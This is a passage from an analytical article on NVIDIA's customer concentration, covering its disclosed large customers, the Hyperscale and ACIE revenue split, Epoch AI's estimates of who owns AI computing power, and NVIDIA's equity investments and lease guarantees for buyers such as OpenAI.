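The sizes of these deals allow a rough check on the purchases. Anthropic is renting the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors, according to AllMind AI's *SpaceX to rent Memphis data center to Anthropic in big AI tie-up*. Google has agreed to pay $920 million a month for about 110,000 processors, according to Rallies' *Google Signs $920M Monthly Deal for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs*. If these are separate from Anthropic's, and if NVIDIA received $40,000 per processor, including networking, the 330,000 processors would have cost about $13 billion. A smaller total in the table would have been a serious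 problem for Munster's theory, but the table shows $29.5 billion. The rest would have to be equipment that SpaceX uses itself or had not yet installed.

NVIDIA counts AI clouds such as CoreWeave in ACIE, even though they also rent out chips, so a company that starts renting out its data centers might be expected to stay in ACIE too. NVIDIA defines Hyperscale as public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and it's not obvious that a company renting to a few very large customers is a public cloud.

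SpaceX is still the best candidate anyone has proposed. NVIDIA has named it as a customer elsewhere, announcing in August that SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, would use NVIDIA's new Vera processors and expand Grok's infrastructure with Vera Rubin systems (NVIDIA, 2026). But if SpaceX is the company in the table, it was not one of the three large direct customers of the April quarter, because the company in the table accounted for $5.2 billion of purchases and the smallest of the three spent at least $12.6 billion.

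### How many of the three could be hyperscalers?

The tables also show that at most two of those three customers could have been hyperscalers. Allowing for rounding, the three together bought at least $42.8 billion of equipment in the April 2026 quarter, but the May table lists only $37.9 billion of Hyperscale revenue for that quarter. The August table raises this to $43.1 billion by adding the company with $5.2 billion, which was too small to be one of the three.

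So if NVIDIA counts hyperscalers' own data-center purchases under Hyperscale, at least one of the three customers was not a hyperscaler buying for itself. If the headquarters test holds, that customer was an American server maker, distributor, AI cloud or AI lab. Among the server makers, Dell would fit, and Supermicro is also possible. To be that customer, an AI cloud such as CoreWeave would have needed to account for about two-fifths of all ACIE revenue that quarter.

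Two hyperscalers are possible, but they would have left less than $12 billion for all the others, a very uneven split. According to 龙, Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief financial officer, said in February that the five largest cloud and hyperscale customers accounted for more than half of Data Center revenue. If she was describing the January quarter and the share was only slightly above half, the five averaged a little over $6 billion each.

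One hyperscaler could easily be among the unnamed customers, most obviously as the largest on the July 2026 list. That customer's purchases of about $15 billion would have taken up nearly all of Dell's AI-server revenue, which makes Dell a less likely match. The Information's reasoning about in-house chips would make Microsoft and Meta the leading candidates, but no published purchase figures favor one over the other.

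## What the disclosures show about who holds AI computing power

Five companies own about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. Other evidence supports this better than NVIDIA's 10% figures do, because a customer's share of NVIDIA's revenue is a poor guide to how much computing power it owns. Revenue share is an even poorer guide to how much computing power a customer uses.

### From revenue to computing power

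A server maker that accounts for 16% of NVIDIA's revenue may be building for dozens of owners, while a cloud company that buys through several server makers may not appear in the disclosures at all. NVIDIA does give one figure that goes beyond direct customers, an estimate that 76% of its fiscal 2026 Data Center revenue from Taiwanese customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe.

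Taiwanese customers spent $42.3 billion that year, and up to $32 billion (76%) of that was for American and European end customers. Adding this to the roughly $150 billion that American direct customers spent raises the total from 69% of NVIDIA's revenue to about 84%. This is a rough guide because NVIDIA gives no matching estimate of how much the American direct customers sold on to buyers elsewhere. The 76% also doesn't measure concentration, because it doesn't depend on the number of end customers.

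NVIDIA's revenue includes networking equipment as well as computing chips. In the quarter to October 2025, networking brought in $8.19 billion of the $51.21 billion in Data Center revenue, or 16%, according to Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%*. Networking revenue had grown 162% in a year, and computing revenue 56%. If two customers account for the same share of NVIDIA's revenue, one that buys its switches and cables elsewhere gets more chips than one that buys everything from NVIDIA.

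A quarter's revenue also measures only what customers added to the equipment they already had. NVIDIA's Data Center revenue totaled about $581 billion from February 2024 to October 2026. The one direct customer above 10% of revenue in the July 2026 quarter spent about $15.4 billion, less than 3% of that total. That customer could have been buying on this scale for years or could have only just started.

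### Hyperscale and ACIE

NVIDIA splits its Data Center revenue into Hyperscale (the largest cloud and consumer internet companies) and ACIE (AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses). This split is closer to a measure of who owns the computing power than the customer-concentration figures are. In the quarter to October 2026, Hyperscale accounted for 56% of Data Center revenue.

The first three columns of figures below use NVIDIA's current classification. The last column shows what ACIE's share would be if NVIDIA had not moved the unnamed company from ACIE to Hyperscale in the July 2026 quarter.

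| Quarter to | Hyperscale | ACIE | ACIE share | ACIE share before the move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | $10.9 billion | $11.6 billion | 52% | 53% |
| July 2024 | $13.4 billion | $12.9 billion | 49% | 60% |
| October 2024 | $15.6 billion | $15.1 billion | 49% | 56% |
| January 2025 | $19.9 billion | $15.6 billion | 44% | 46% |
| April 2025 | $22.3 billion | $16.9 billion | 43% | 55% |
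| July 2025 | $24.2 billion | $16.9 billion | 41% | 42% |
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 31% | 41% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 32% | 46% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 43% | 50% |
| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 45% | Not published |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 44% | Not published |

Colette Kress, NVIDIA's finance chief, argued in August 2026 that the company's growth was spreading beyond the hyperscalers. She told analysts that other customers "will represent roughly half" of the data-center business (Estrada, 2026). The article's headline, *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from*, turned her forecast into a statement about the present. Those customers' share was 45% in the quarter she was reporting on.

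ACIE accounted for 56% of the growth in Data Center revenue over the past year, which supports her. The longer-term figures don't, because ACIE's share of that revenue fell from 52% in early 2024 to 31% as the hyperscalers' spending rose sharply, and it has since recovered only part of the loss. The buyer base is wider than it was in late 2025 but narrower than in early 2024.

This trend depends heavily on how one company is classified. With that company in ACIE, the low point would have been 41% instead of 31%, and ACIE would already have reached half of Data Center revenue in April 2026. It is a sign of how concentrated the purchases are that one customer can change the share by 10 percentage points or more.

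ACIE revenue doesn't necessarily represent computing power spread among many companies outside the hyperscalers. NVIDIA doesn't disclose how many companies account for most of that revenue, and hyperscalers use some of the equipment. In its July 2026 10-Q, NVIDIA listed hyperscalers' use of AI clouds among the reasons for ACIE's growth. If Microsoft rents a data center full of chips from an AI cloud, NVIDIA records the sale under ACIE even though Microsoft decides what runs there.

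### Independent estimates of ownership

The research group Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of who owns AI chips, which it announced in April in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The estimates cover the largest American hyperscalers and cloud companies, the AI developer xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. They list a significant minority of the world's chips under "Other".

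Epoch AI reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Its *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around 25% of all the computing power sold since 2022, about three-quarters of it from TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself.

NVIDIA's filings omit all of those TPUs. By these estimates, Google owns the most AI computing power, but its chips from NVIDIA and other outside suppliers account for only about 6% of the world's total. Google could therefore be absent from NVIDIA's list of 10% customers and still own more computing power than any company on it. The other four hyperscalers, including Amazon, rely mostly on NVIDIA, which weakens the suggestion that Amazon's own chips keep it from being one of NVIDIA's largest customers.

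Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* compares different chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an older NVIDIA chip. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s. This measures the chips' top speed and doesn't account for how much useful work their owners get out of them. In January 2026, Epoch AI put the world's total at more than 15 million H100 equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Google's quarter of that would be nearly 4 million.

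Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from the designers' revenue, and then divides them among owners using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs the calculation many times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. It publishes the median result, with a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

If the ranges for Microsoft's and Meta's NVIDIA chips overlap, that doesn't necessarily mean Meta might own more than Microsoft. Part of each range reflects uncertainty about how many chips NVIDIA sold in total, and a higher total would raise both companies' holdings together. Epoch AI is least certain about most hyperscalers' shares of NVIDIA chips before 2024 and Oracle's before 2025.

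NVIDIA's own figures provide a rough check on the ownership estimates. Google's TPUs make up about 19% of the world's AI computing power. Excluding them, the five hyperscalers own about 59% of the rest. Hyperscale accounted for 59% of NVIDIA's Data Center revenue over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The match is partly luck, because the remaining chips include some from AMD, Amazon and Huawei, and NVIDIA's Hyperscale category may not cover the same five companies. It is also not independent confirmation, since Epoch AI uses NVIDIA's disclosures to divide the chips among owners.

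Epoch AI's comparison of the four largest owners also stops at the end of 2025, so it does not cover NVIDIA's sales since then. NVIDIA's Data Center revenue in the three quarters to October 2026 was $272 billion, almost as much as the $309 billion of the previous two fiscal years combined. Despite the rise of ACIE, Hyperscale's share of all Data Center revenue since the start of fiscal 2025 has slipped only from 59% to 58%.

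Racks may take weeks or months to assemble, ship and install after a chip designer records the revenue, so some of the computing power in these estimates is not yet running. The estimates for China leave out smuggled chips.

### Owners and users

Most leading AI developers rent their computing power. Epoch AI attributes a rented chip to the cloud company that owns it. It lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major independent developer that owned most of the computing power it used. Anthropic has since added SpaceX as a supplier. In November 2026, NVIDIA announced that Anthropic would get more of NVIDIA's newest chips through cloud providers, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*.

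A lab that rents from several clouds could use more computing power than some companies in the ownership data, yet not appear in that data or in NVIDIA's list of direct customers. Even Meta, which owns a great deal of computing power, also rents from Google and CoreWeave. Ownership can also overstate how much computing power an AI developer has. Google's chips serve its AI lab, its search and advertising products, and its cloud customers, and Epoch AI says it is quite unclear which use is largest.

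To fill this gap, Epoch AI published separate estimates in September 2026 of how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and running their models (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*). Epoch AI argues that both ownership and use influence the course of AI, and it counts policymakers among its intended readers. It says concentrated ownership leaves many labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic, almost entirely dependent on the five hyperscalers for computing power.

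### NVIDIA's money

Many of the newer buyers depend on NVIDIA for financing, which complicates Kress's argument about a wider customer base. At the end of July 2026, NVIDIA held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised another $25 billion. The $99 billion is the value on NVIDIA's books, including large gains, and NVIDIA doesn't disclose how much of it is stakes in customers.

The cash NVIDIA has spent is a better measure of how much it may be supporting its own sales. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that NVIDIA bought $58.1 billion of other companies' stock in the nine months to October 2026, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier. ACIE revenue over the same nine months was $120 billion. If all the money spent on stock had returned to NVIDIA as orders from ACIE customers, it would have made up a little under half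 of that revenue.

The real proportion may be much lower. For example, NVIDIA has invested in Anthropic, but Anthropic rents its chips, so the money can only return to NVIDIA through a cloud company, and some of it will pay for Google's and Amazon's chips instead. But new equity often lets a company borrow more, so a dollar from NVIDIA may support more than a dollar of orders.

Kress offered evidence that most of the money comes from sources other than NVIDIA. She said venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing. NVIDIA added $31 billion to its stakes in private companies over nearly the same period, which is less than 8% of the total she cited. NVIDIA's investments alone can't explain the boom in funding, though they may encourage others to invest.

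NVIDIA also supports AI clouds that buy its equipment by agreeing to pay for computing capacity they fail to sell. It introduced these agreements in the July 2026 quarter. A cloud can still sell the capacity to others at a better price, which reduces NVIDIA's obligation and may give NVIDIA a share of the revenue. The commitments typically last six years and totaled $36 billion at the end of July. They let a cloud order chips before it has found enough customers, because NVIDIA bears much of the risk that the cloud never finds them.

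By October the total had fallen to $32 billion, as Osmonbekov reported. The cloud providers may have found other customers, but the total also falls when NVIDIA uses the capacity itself.

In the largest commitment, NVIDIA agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on leases that an OpenAI affiliate will take at a data-center campus in Pike County, Ohio. The site's developer, SB Energy, will lease out buildings with about 4.25 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. If OpenAI defaults, NVIDIA must cover defined parts of the rent and power bills. In exchange, the campus will use only NVIDIA's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

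The $105 billion is the most NVIDIA could have to pay. Each guarantee takes effect only when its lease begins, and NVIDIA expects the first of nine construction phases to be ready in fiscal 2029. The guaranteed amount then falls over each 20-year lease, and the guarantees end early if OpenAI obtains a satisfactory credit rating. The guarantees can't have paid for any of the sales NVIDIA has reported so far, but they may secure a large buyer for later ones. NVIDIA's guarantees for other customers were $3.5 billion in the July report. Kress put the total for all customers at $118 billion in November, which implies that the guarantees for other customers had grown to about $13 billion.

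### Does concentration endanger NVIDIA?

Dave Novosel points out, as reassurance, that the largest customers are rich. That is a good answer to the fear that a customer will be unable to pay, but a rich customer could still choose to buy less. Even so, when the largest customer of the April 2026 quarter roughly halved its spending the next quarter, NVIDIA's total revenue still grew by 18%.

The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz sees the hyperscalers' wealth as part of the danger because it pays for chips that could replace NVIDIA's. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, Tunguz (2026) argues that AI clouds and labs are NVIDIA's best defense because they build no competing chips, and that NVIDIA is weakening that defense by becoming stricter about financing them. He notes that ACIE's share of Data Center revenue fell from 45.3% to 44.1% in the October quarter. That is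 weak evidence, because the drop was only about one point in one quarter and ACIE revenue still grew 18%. His claim that labs build no competing chips also has an exception, since SpaceX is developing its own.

Selling to AI clouds and labs reduces NVIDIA's dependence on hyperscalers, but these companies have less cash, so NVIDIA is more likely to have to finance them. Tunguz sees signs of this in the time NVIDIA takes to collect payment, which rose from 45 to 60 days of sales in the July 2026 quarter after eight quarters between 43 and 46. NVIDIA instead attributes the increase to longer payment terms for investment-grade customers, which by definition have strong credit.

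James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that NVIDIA is "double exposed" because both its sales and the value of its stakes in AI companies will fall if AI spending falters. Losses on the stakes could be large, since gains on equity investments supplied $23.7 billion, or 17%, of NVIDIA's pre-tax income in the first half of fiscal 2027. In the October quarter, the gains were only $1.8 billion.

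Kisner also thinks NVIDIA generates enough cash to afford the investments. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives was more optimistic, telling Estrada in August that NVIDIA's results had helped resolve some concerns about financing in the technology sector. But strong sales do little to resolve those concerns, because NVIDIA records revenue when it delivers the equipment, and some of its promises to support the buyers run for years afterward.
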